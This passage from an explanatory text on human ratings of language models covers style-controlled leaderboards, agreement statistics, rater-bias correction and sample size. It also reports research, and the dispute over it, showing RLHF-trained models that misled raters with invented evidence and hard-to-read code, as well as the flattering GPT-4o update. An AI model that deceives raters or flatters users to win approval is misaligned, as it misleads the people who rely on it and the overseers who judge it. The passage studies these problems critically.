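For example, suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is a log odds of 0.405. LMSYS estimated the length coefficient at 0.249. If A's answers are always one unit longer on the rescaled measure, then β_A − β_B = 0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156, and A would win about 54% of votes between answers of equal length. If they are always two units longer, the difference is −0.093, and B would win slightly more than half of those votes.

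The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were much smaller, at 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. A feature's coefficient can therefore also reflect other things that tend to accompany the feature.

Controlling for all four features moved several models a long way. "Hard prompts" are a more demanding subset, and models can share a rank.

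| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The site, later renamed LMArena, then tested a version that also controls for emoji and emotional tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that with these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Length was still by far the strongest influence, with a coefficient of 0.238 compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone.

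Style control appears to have become the default for ordinary chat. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records, however, that the site returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects in search. Scale AI corrects its main ranking for both style and loading time. In its September 2025 results, this correction moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

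The main difficulty is that length and structure are sometimes part of what makes an answer good. Someone installing software needs every step, and a numbered list makes the steps easier to follow. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the problem can make an answer longer and more accurate. If better answers are often longer for reasons like these, the regression attributes some of their quality to length and penalizes the models that wrote them. It also applies one average coefficient to every prompt, although extra length may help in an answer about taxes but annoy in a reply to a greeting.

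Whether to use the correction therefore depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If a company wants to know which chatbot people would rather use, the uncorrected ranking is the relevant one, because style is part of the product. If it wants to compare the content of the answers, the corrected ranking comes closer to measuring that, but the correction can't add information that raters never supplied. A vote for a confidently stated falsehood still counts in that answer's favor, however well the regression accounts for headers. Publishing both rankings lets readers see how much the results depend on style.

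### Training on approval

A bias that raters share can grow when developers train models on their ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters miss certain errors, the training can favor answers that contain them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to recognize. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to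 decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated human judgments of answers to this kind of question and once with one that learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for programs that passed two simple tests, imitating how the students checked code. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

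| Training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. In the first row, the raters did worse than a coin toss. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because raters in the reading task used the full three minutes before and after the models were trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The trained reading models produced more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the raters' own three to five tests.

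Taking a majority vote would make matters worse here, because voting helps only when raters are right more often than wrong. Suppose that each of five raters independently accepts a wrong answer with the probability in the first row. Before training, the majority would accept 33% of wrong answers, compared with 41% for a single rater. After training, the majority would accept 77%, compared with 65% for a single rater.

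Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF produces such models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by learning to sound convincing.

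Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used the general reward model, but with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human study or the other two setups. The original training had also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect in that task.

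In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended their setup as realistic. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that developers with less computing power still cut texts short. But a reward model that is given no passage has less information than a hurried person who is given all of it. The human results are still good evidence that careful people can become worse at judging a model's answers while their approval rises, but weak evidence of how often standard training causes this.

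*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general concern with a different training experiment. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of answers received a perfect satisfaction score, and empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

People often rate a model more highly when it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality than less flattering ones and trusted the model more. This held both when they read about hypothetical situations and when they talked to the model.

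Two later studies suggest that the preference has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the ordinary version of an AI scored higher for satisfaction and trust than deliberately flattering versions. It also scored higher than a version with an "objective" persona, averaging 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust against 3.76 and 3.73. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Participants noticed the strongest flattery, and in most conditions they found mildly supportive responses warmest. Raters may therefore penalize open flattery but still reward a model for being slightly too agreeable.

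The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 passed its user trial despite being too agreeable. The trial recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. None of these measures would distinguish good advice from advice that users merely liked. Before release, OpenAI had no test designed to detect flattery, and the model generally did well on its other behavioral tests. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but they had not been asked to look for flattery specifically, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone.

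OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

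This account comes from OpenAI itself and gives no figures from the trial. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might together have made the model more flattering. The company said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and would hold back a model because of testers' concerns even when user trials looked good.

A few experts' unease shouldn't automatically override the judgment of thousands of users, since experts can share biases too. But evaluators can use that unease to decide what to test next. In this case, OpenAI could have checked whether the new model endorsed more bad decisions than the old one.

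### Tests for shared bias

To detect a shared bias, evaluators need to compare ratings with something the bias does not affect. For example, they can extend the planted-error test from the previous section by putting the same error in an assertive and a hesitant version of an answer and showing each rater only one. Suppose 60 of 100 raters catch the error in the hesitant version and 40 of 100 in the assertive one. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34. Evaluators should repeat the test with many answers, because the wording of one may be unusual.

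Researchers can test whether style affects accuracy ratings by writing two versions of a correct answer that make the same claims in different styles. Someone other than the writer should check that the claims match. If raters score a version with bullet points as more accurate, the formatting is biasing their accuracy scores. If they only find it clearer, the bullet points may be a real advantage. Length is harder to test because a longer version with the same claims has to contain padding, which raters may reasonably dislike.

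Small tests of whether raters prefer formatted answers are rarely conclusive. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared formatted and plain versions of 30 answers and chose the formatted one 57% of the time, which could easily be due to chance.

To measure flattery, evaluators can ask a model the same questions with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X". *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses this design. Questions that the model gets wrong both times add equally to both error rates, so the increase measures how often the user's opinion changed a correct answer into a wrong one. Evaluators can also test the raters by having people who hold the mistaken opinion score both an answer that agrees with them and one that politely corrects them.

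Another test has raters score an answer as they normally would, then score it again after checking its facts with a reference sheet or extra time. Suppose model A's average falls from 5.6 to 4.7 and model B's falls from 5.2 to 5.0. B is now ahead, and raters had initially given A credit for claims they rejected after checking. A second group should rate the answers twice without checking anything, because people often change their scores the second time anyway.

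If checking every answer is too expensive, asking raters to look for specific errors before they give an overall score may help a little. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed errors more closely when raters worked in this order. However, it also steers raters toward the errors they are asked about, and they still have to notice them.

The most direct test of advice is to find out later whether it worked. A software company could randomly assign users to one of two models, record their immediate ratings, and check a week later whether the problem had come back. It should check its own records where it can instead of surveying users, since those whose problem returned may be less likely to respond, or more likely to respond angrily. Some outcomes take too long to observe or have too many other causes for this test to work. A person who follows a chatbot's advice to leave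 a job may not know for years whether the advice was good.

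## Measuring agreement and correcting for rater differences

Researchers usually summarize the quality of human ratings with one agreement statistic. The same ratings can produce very different values depending on the formula, and no single value shows whether raters differ in strictness, interpret the criterion differently or make occasional mistakes. Statistical models can separate some of these causes and adjust scores for them, but only if researchers assigned answers to raters in a suitable way.

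### Five measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers that two raters label the same way, but it includes agreement by chance. Unofficial Google Data Science gives the example of two people who label images without looking at them. Each rolls a die and reports a guitar only on a six. They agree 72% of the time (5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6 ≈ 0.72).

The other common measures try to allow for this.

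| Measure | Formula | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | p_o = answers labeled the same / all answers | A first look |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | Two raters and unordered labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − D_o / D_e | Several raters, ordered scores or missing ratings |
| Gwet's AC1 | (p_o − p_g) / (1 − p_g) | Unordered labels when one label dominates |
| Intraclass correlation | variance between answers / total variance | Numerical scores |

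Kappa's p_e is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each used each label as often as they did in the study. In alpha, D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole study. Evaluators choose how to weight disagreements. If they use squared differences, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. Weighted kappa similarly gives partial credit when two raters' scores are close. Alpha also handles missing data, as *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out, so it suits studies in which each rater sees only some of the answers.

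Suppose two physicians mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail and agree on 90 of them. If each passes 90 answers, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each passes 50, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

| | Each passes 90 | Each passes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass / both fail / disagree | 85 / 5 / 10 | 45 / 45 / 10 |
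| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Statisticians often call the low kappa in the first column a paradox. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed AC1 as a more stable alternative. For two labels, its chance term is p_g = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the raters pass. This term is largest when the labels split evenly and shrinks as one label takes over, whereas kappa's chance term grows. In the first column p_g is only 0.18, so AC1 is 0.88.

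But the low kappa also reflects real disagreement about which answers should fail. Each physician in the first column failed ten answers, but they had only five of those in common, so when one failed an answer, the other agreed half the time. In the second column, the other agreed nine times out of ten. The first pair is therefore much less dependable for finding dangerous answers, and AC1 does not show this. The low kappa matters less if the purpose of the study is to estimate the overall pass rate.

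### Why fixed thresholds mislead

A rule such as "kappa must be at least 0.6" would accept the second pair of physicians and reject the first, although both pairs disagreed on ten answers. An evaluator could also meet the threshold by adding bad answers that everyone fails, without improving the raters.

Thresholds are even less useful when researchers carry them over from one measure to another. In *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a medical test, two physicians checked 292 machine-written grading criteria. One approved 95.9% and the other 91.1%. Their AC1 was 0.89, which the researchers called "almost perfect", citing a scale that Landis and Koch published for kappa in 1977. The approval rates and the AC1 together imply a kappa of only about 0.22. They also imply that one physician rejected 12 criteria and the other 26, with about five rejected by both, so the physicians did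 not agree much about which criteria were faulty.

Researchers handle skewed labels in different ways. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because one label dominates its validation sets by design, and reports raw agreement and AC1 among other figures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports kappa and alpha alongside raw agreement. Reporting them together is better for readers. Publishing the counts, as in the first row of the table above, is better still, because anyone can then calculate whichever measure they prefer and see how often raters agreed about the rarer label.

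### One rater or the average of nine

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the answer, the rater's severity and noise. It is the share of the variance that comes from the answers:

ICC for one rater = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_noise)

ICC for the average of k raters = V_answers / (V_answers + (V_raters + V_noise) / k)

Researchers write the intraclass correlation for a single rater's scores as ICC(2,1) and for the average of k raters' scores as ICC(2,k). ICC(2,k) is always at least as high, because averaging reduces the variance that comes from raters. A reader who mistakes it for ICC(2,1) will overestimate the reliability of individual raters.

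Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers by a small GPT-2 model from 0 to 100 and reported an ICC(2,k) of 0.996. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of an average, R, into that of a single rater:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R) = 0.996 / (9 − 8 × 0.996) = 0.965

The average correlation between pairs of raters, 0.967, is consistent with this estimate. The conversion changes little here because the raters agreed so closely. Such close agreement on a 100-point scale is rare for open-ended answers, and is a reason to check that the raters worked separately.

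With more typical data, the average of several raters' scores is much more reliable than a single rater's scores. If the average of nine raters has a reliability of 0.90, a single rater has a reliability of 0.50. In the SummEval data, the average of five crowd workers had a reliability of about 0.82, and a single worker's would be about 0.48.

The relevant reliability figure depends on how people will use the ratings. A study that ranks models by the average of nine scores should report the reliability of that average. If a hospital plans to have one nurse check each answer, it needs the figure for a single rater.

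### The many-facet Rasch model

An agreement figure such as alpha describes a whole set of ratings but does not correct any of them. If strict raters scored more of model A's answers than of other models' answers, A's average is too low, regardless of alpha. Many exam boards use the many-facet Rasch model to correct for differences in rater strictness.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the model to ratings of machine-written summaries. It predicts the odds that a rater gives a summary one score rather than the score just below it:

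log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

- θ is the quality of the summary.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since high scores may be harder to earn for coverage than for coherence.
- ρ is the rater's severity.
- τ_k is the threshold for reaching score k from the score below. In this version each rater has their own thresholds, which helps to identify people who avoid both ends of the scale.

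Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.0, the criterion's difficulty is 0.2 and the threshold between a 5 and a 6 is 0.3. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log odds are 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0, so a rater choosing between a 5 and a 6 has a 73% chance of giving a 6. For a severe rater at +0.5, the log odds are 0 and the chance is 50%. In practice, software estimates the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that best explain all the observed scores, and evaluators then compare the estimated qualities (θ) instead of the raw averages.

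### Why raters have to overlap

The statistical model can estimate rater severity only if the raters' assignments overlap, either directly or through other raters. If rater 1 scores only language model A's answers and gives them 4.2 on average, while rater 2 scores only language model B's and gives them 4.8, B may be better or rater 2 may be more generous. There is no way to tell which from these scores.

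Now suppose both raters also score the same 30 answers, and rater 1 averages 0.9 points lower on them. If this gap holds for the other answers too, A is really ahead by about 0.3. The model can also compare raters who share no answers, such as raters 1 and 3 if each shares some with rater 2, but the estimates are unreliable when they depend on a long chain of small overlaps. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five ratings per answer as an example of adequate replication, but warn that this isn't enough if separate groups of raters never score the same material.

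### A ranking that changed

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used data from an OpenAI study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources: 17 model versions, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. The raters used 7-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low figures to the large number of 7s the raters gave.

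Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe, and rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale. On raw averages, the model T5 ranked highest among the machine systems. After correction for these rater differences, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on, so a severe rater lowered every source's average, as with the translators in the study by Freitag and colleagues. Second, part of the change also appeared in another statistical model that only rescaled the scores and did not account for rater severity.

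A larger problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit the Rasch model separately to each source, because the data could not support a joint model with source as a term. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, so a quality of 1.0 for T5 may not mean the same as 1.0 for another model. They fairly describe their results as a "proof-of-concept rather than a definitive measurement analysis". They show that a correction can change a ranking, but not that the corrected ranking is right.

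### What the correction leaves out

The standard model assumes that a rater is equally strict with every answer. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists ways in which this and related assumptions can fail. Raters differ in consistency, may judge some people's work more harshly than others', and their standards can drift as they go through a batch. If a physician becomes stricter during the day, no single severity correction fits all of their ratings. More flexible models can capture such patterns, but they need more data.

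Evaluators can look for these failures in the residuals, the differences between actual scores and the scores the model predicts. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a tradition that treats poor fit as information about the criteria, the raters or the construct, not as a reason to add terms until the model fits. For example, if one criterion fits badly for every rater, its wording may be the problem.

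Correcting for severity also helps little when raters are almost equally severe, as with HealthBench's physicians. The model measures each rater against the others, so it cannot detect a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory is a framework for estimating how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each source. In the simplest design, every rater scores every answer, and the variation has three parts: differences between answers, differences in severity between raters, and a remainder that combines noise with the interaction between raters and answers. An interaction means that a rater is harsher on some answers than on others. When each rater scores each answer only once, the interaction cannot be separated from noise.

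Adding a third factor divides the variance in scores into seven parts. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), these are the effects of student, task and rater, the three pairwise interactions, and the three-way interaction, which includes the noise.

Suppose the variance in scores is 0.5 between answers, 0.1 between raters and 0.4 in the remainder. The reliability of one rater's scores then depends on how they are used. If only the order of the answers matters and the same raters score all of them, differences in rater severity do not count as error, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56. If the exact score matters, for example because answers scoring above 5 go into a product, these differences also count as error, and the dependability coefficient is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.50.

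Evaluators can also use the split to decide what to fix. In this example, perfectly correcting for severity would remove only the 0.1, so they would gain more from a clearer criterion or more raters. In a decision study, researchers put other numbers of raters into the same formulas to predict the reliability of a future study. With four raters, dependability would rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 0.80.

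### Good scores on poor labels

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) shows how much ordinary metrics can hide when the human ratings are weak. The study used ratings of mathematics lessons taught by about 300 American fourth- and fifth-grade teachers. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed certification exams and attended calibration meetings every two weeks, but they still agreed only weakly. For example, the correlation between two raters' scores for the quality of a teacher's explanations was 0.27.

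Hardy compared the human raters with two kinds of automated rater. The first were encoders, language models that turn text into numbers for a classifier, which were trained on transcripts and human scores. The second were GPT models from an earlier study, which were given prompts but no such training. On explanations, the encoders' correlation with a randomly chosen human was 0.46, well above the humans' correlation with one another. The encoders' correlation was higher than the humans' on all 13 criteria, which looks like superhuman performance.

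Much of this advantage is to be expected from averaging. An encoder trained on many people's scores learns roughly what score a typical rater would give, without any one person's noise. If two humans correlate at 0.27, a perfect prediction of their shared judgment would correlate with either of them at √0.27, or 0.52. An encoder can therefore correlate with a rater at 0.46, higher than another human does, and still predict the shared judgment imperfectly.

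The generalizability analysis gave a different result. It estimated how much of the variation in ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers rather than the particular lesson, the part of the lesson or the rater.

| | Humans | Encoders | GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correcting students' errors | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Imprecise mathematical language | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
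| All criteria together | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.007 |

The encoders' scores for explanations contained no detectable information about which teachers explained things better. Hardy suggests that the encoders had picked up ways of speaking that tend to accompany high scores. The human figures are low too, but not all of the remaining variation is error, since a good teacher can give a poor lesson. Someone who only wanted to judge individual lessons would count variation between a teacher's lessons as real.

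Hardy also estimated each rater's bias with a model that assumes every rating is an imperfect measurement of a hidden true score. The GPT models rated Black teachers lower than white teachers with the same estimated true score. A correlation averaged over all teachers would not reveal this. But the true scores are estimated from the ratings, so the method could miss a bias that all the raters shared.

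The same analysis works for comparing language models if models replace teachers and answers replace lessons. It then estimates how much of a rating reflects a lasting difference between models and how much reflects chance effects of a particular prompt or answer.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When raters choose labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", evaluators often take a majority vote, which gives a careless rater as much say as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, weights raters by their estimated accuracy without needing to know the right answers. It works in a loop:

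1. Guess the true label of each answer, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate how often that rater calls a safe answer unsafe, and the reverse.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the loop estimates that rater 1 is right 95% of the time and raters 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time, whichever label is true. Suppose also that half of all answers are unsafe. Rater 1 marks an answer as unsafe, and the other two mark it as safe. If the answer is unsafe, the probability of these three votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is safe, the probability is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the answer is unsafe is therefore 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or 89%, even though the majority marked it as safe.

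The method estimates separate error rates for each label, so it can identify a rater who approves almost everything. It does not account for some answers being harder to judge than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that a related model, GLAD, accounts for this difficulty but gives each rater only one overall ability score.

Dawid-Skene also assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites research showing that correlated errors can reverse the most probable label. If raters 2 and 3 both trust confident answers, they will often be wrong together. The method may then raise its accuracy estimates for them because they agree, and lower its estimate for the one person who checked the facts. Including some answers with known labels reduces this risk. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of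 how well models understand video and sound, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used it to set each person's starting error rates.

### Is disagreement an error?

Dawid-Skene assumes that every answer has one true label and that anyone who gives a different label has made a mistake. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) rejects this assumption. Aroyo and Welty asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed. One sentence reported that when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Some readers inferred that antibiotics treat typhus, while others thought the sentence expressed no clear relation. Everyone agreed on another sentence, which called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, so the amount of disagreement showed which sentence was vague.

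Aroyo and Welty also found that stricter guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because raters had to make choices they did not believe in. A rule for doubtful cases, such as how to count an implied warning, is harmless if readers know about it, but the higher agreement that follows doesn't show that raters understand the answers better.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) argue in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority votes on hate speech and emotion can be inconsistent, since two posts containing the same phrase may get opposite labels because different people voted. They trained classifiers to predict each rater's labels separately. On seven tasks, these did as well as or better than classifiers trained on the majority label, and their uncertainty matched the raters' disagreement more closely. In a review of research on data labeling from 2020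 to 2025, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

This evidence supports keeping individual ratings, which takes almost no extra effort and lets researchers calculate a majority vote later. It does not show that every dissenting label is valid. Aroyo and Welty make the much broader claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative", but their examples are mostly sentences with vague wording or overlapping categories. A rater who accepts the false claim that Michael Collins walked on the Moon has made an error, no matter how many others accept it.

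*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Most evaluations of language models contain both. If two raters disagree about a model's suggestion of a gold necklace as a gift, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have missed that the user is allergic to gold.

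### Telling the two apart

The most direct way to separate labeling mistakes from differences of interpretation is to ask raters about their own labels later. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. They later judged whether the pooled labels and explanations made sense, without knowing whose they were. A label was probably a mistake if the person who gave it later rejected their own reasoning. If they stand by it and others still disagree, the raters more likely interpret the item differently. The method is laborious, since 500 items required 7,732 of these later judgments, but evaluators can use it on a sample of disputed answers.

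In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used these data to test whether disagreement came from difficult items or from lasting differences between people. They modeled the chance that one person would accept another's label and explanation. If there is one shared truth, most of the variance should come from the items, since some confuse everybody. If people have different standards, more of it should come from individuals and from particular pairs who tend to accept or reject each other's reasoning.

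Chew and colleagues report a variance of 1.16 for the person judging, 0.94 for the item and 0.23 for the pair, and conclude that individual interpretation describes the task better than a single truth. The figures are less decisive than that, because items mattered almost as much as judges, a judge who rejects many explanations may simply be severe, and there were only four judges. Chew and colleagues themselves call such results "evidence toward, not a proof of" real differences in interpretation, since two raters may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut.

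Another approach is to estimate a separate label for each group of raters, which *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does while still identifying careless raters. In tests on simulated data with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, Dawid-Skene and similar methods kept finding the majority's labels but got more of the minority's wrong as the groups' true opinions diverged. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of how careful each rater was had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes each item has one correct label. However, the simulation follows NUTMEG's own assumptions, and evaluators have to know in advance which groups matter.

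Unofficial Google Data Science describes a simpler check, which divides the agreement between two groups by the square root of the product of the agreement within each group. Suppose kappa is 0.50 among nurses, 0.60 among patients and 0.30 between nurses and patients. The result is 0.30 / √(0.50 × 0.60), or 0.55, so the two groups' typical judgments differ considerably. If the kappa between them were 0.55, the result would be about 1, and inconsistency within the groups would be enough to explain the disagreement between them.

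With repeated ratings, evaluators can often recognize the cause of a disagreement from its pattern.

| Pattern in the ratings | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A rater changes a score that nobody else shared | A slip | Correct it or average it out |
| A rater scores nearly every answer lower than others do | Severity | Adjust the scores |
| Raters split on certain answers and contradict themselves there | An ambiguous prompt or criterion | Clarify it and collect new ratings |
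| The same people split in the same way each time | Different values, knowledge or readings of the criterion | Ask for their reasons |

A stable difference between groups needs one more test, because it can come from missing knowledge or from different values. Suppose patients find an answer about a drug's side effects alarming and nurses do not. The evaluators can show both groups how common the side effects are and ask them to rate the answer again. If the patients' ratings move close to the nurses', missing knowledge explained most of the difference. If the ratings don't change, an average would describe neither group, and the evaluators should report the two results separately.

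## How many answers and raters are needed

Evaluators who can pay for 1,000 ratings have to decide how many prompts to use, how many ratings to collect on each, and how many raters to hire. When they compare two models, they usually gain more from new prompts than from extra ratings of the same answers. But if they hire only a few raters, the result can stay imprecise no matter how many prompts they use, because each rater may personally prefer one of the models.

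### Prompts, ratings and leanings

Suppose raters see the answers of models A and B to the same prompt and score how much better A's answer is. The variance of the average difference is then:

variance = V_prompt / n + V_rating / (n × k) + V_leaning / r

- n is the number of prompts, k the number of ratings per prompt, and r the number of raters.
- V_prompt is how much A's real advantage varies between prompts, since A may be better at recipes and B at tax questions.
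- V_rating is the noise in a single rating.
- V_leaning is how much raters differ in their overall liking for one model, for example because some enjoy A's chatty tone and others don't.

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The formula assumes that the prompts and raters are random samples and that raters share the work equally. Rater severity does not appear in the formula because a strict rater is strict with both models. Evaluators can estimate the three variances from a pilot study with overlapping ratings, using the methods in the previous section.

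Suppose the prompt variance is 1 and the rating variance is 3, ignoring leanings for now. If 1,000 ratings are collected as one on each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is √(1/1,000 + 3/1,000), or 0.063. If they are collected as five on each of 200 prompts, it is √(1/200 + 3/1,000), or 0.089. Even unlimited ratings on those 200 prompts would only reduce it to √(1/200), or 0.071, which is still larger than with one rating on each of 1,000 prompts.

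Suppose that only five people do all the rating and that their leanings have a variance of 0.1. The leanings alone add a standard error of √(0.1/5), or 0.14, and more prompts do not reduce it. This counts as error only if the claim goes beyond those five people. If a publisher wants to know which model its own five editors prefer, the leanings add no error, because all five were asked. The formula also leaves out bias that the raters share.

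The advice to collect one rating per prompt applies when prompts cost nothing. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as a rating, the most precise design for a given budget has about √(c × V_rating / V_prompt) ratings per prompt. If a prompt costs three times as much as a rating, the variances above give √(3 × 3) = 3 ratings per prompt. GDPval's tasks are expensive to write, so several gradings per task make more sense there than for short chat questions.

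### The chance of detecting a difference

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size, usually by finding it statistically significant. The table shows the power of several designs when A is truly 0.2 points better.

| Prompts × ratings on each | Raters | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | Leanings ignored | 0.063 | 89% |
| 200 × 5 | Leanings ignored | 0.089 | 61% |
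| 1,000 × 1 | 50 | 0.077 | 73% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 5 | 0.155 | 25% |
| 10,000 × 1 | 5 | 0.143 | 29% |

With five raters, using ten times as many prompts raises statistical power by only four percentage points. The figures for five raters are also somewhat optimistic, because five people give only a rough idea of how much raters' leanings vary.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that a study detects. With a standard error of 0.155, A's lead must reach about 0.30 to be significant, so any study that correctly detects A's advantage of 0.2 will report it as at least one and a half times its real size.

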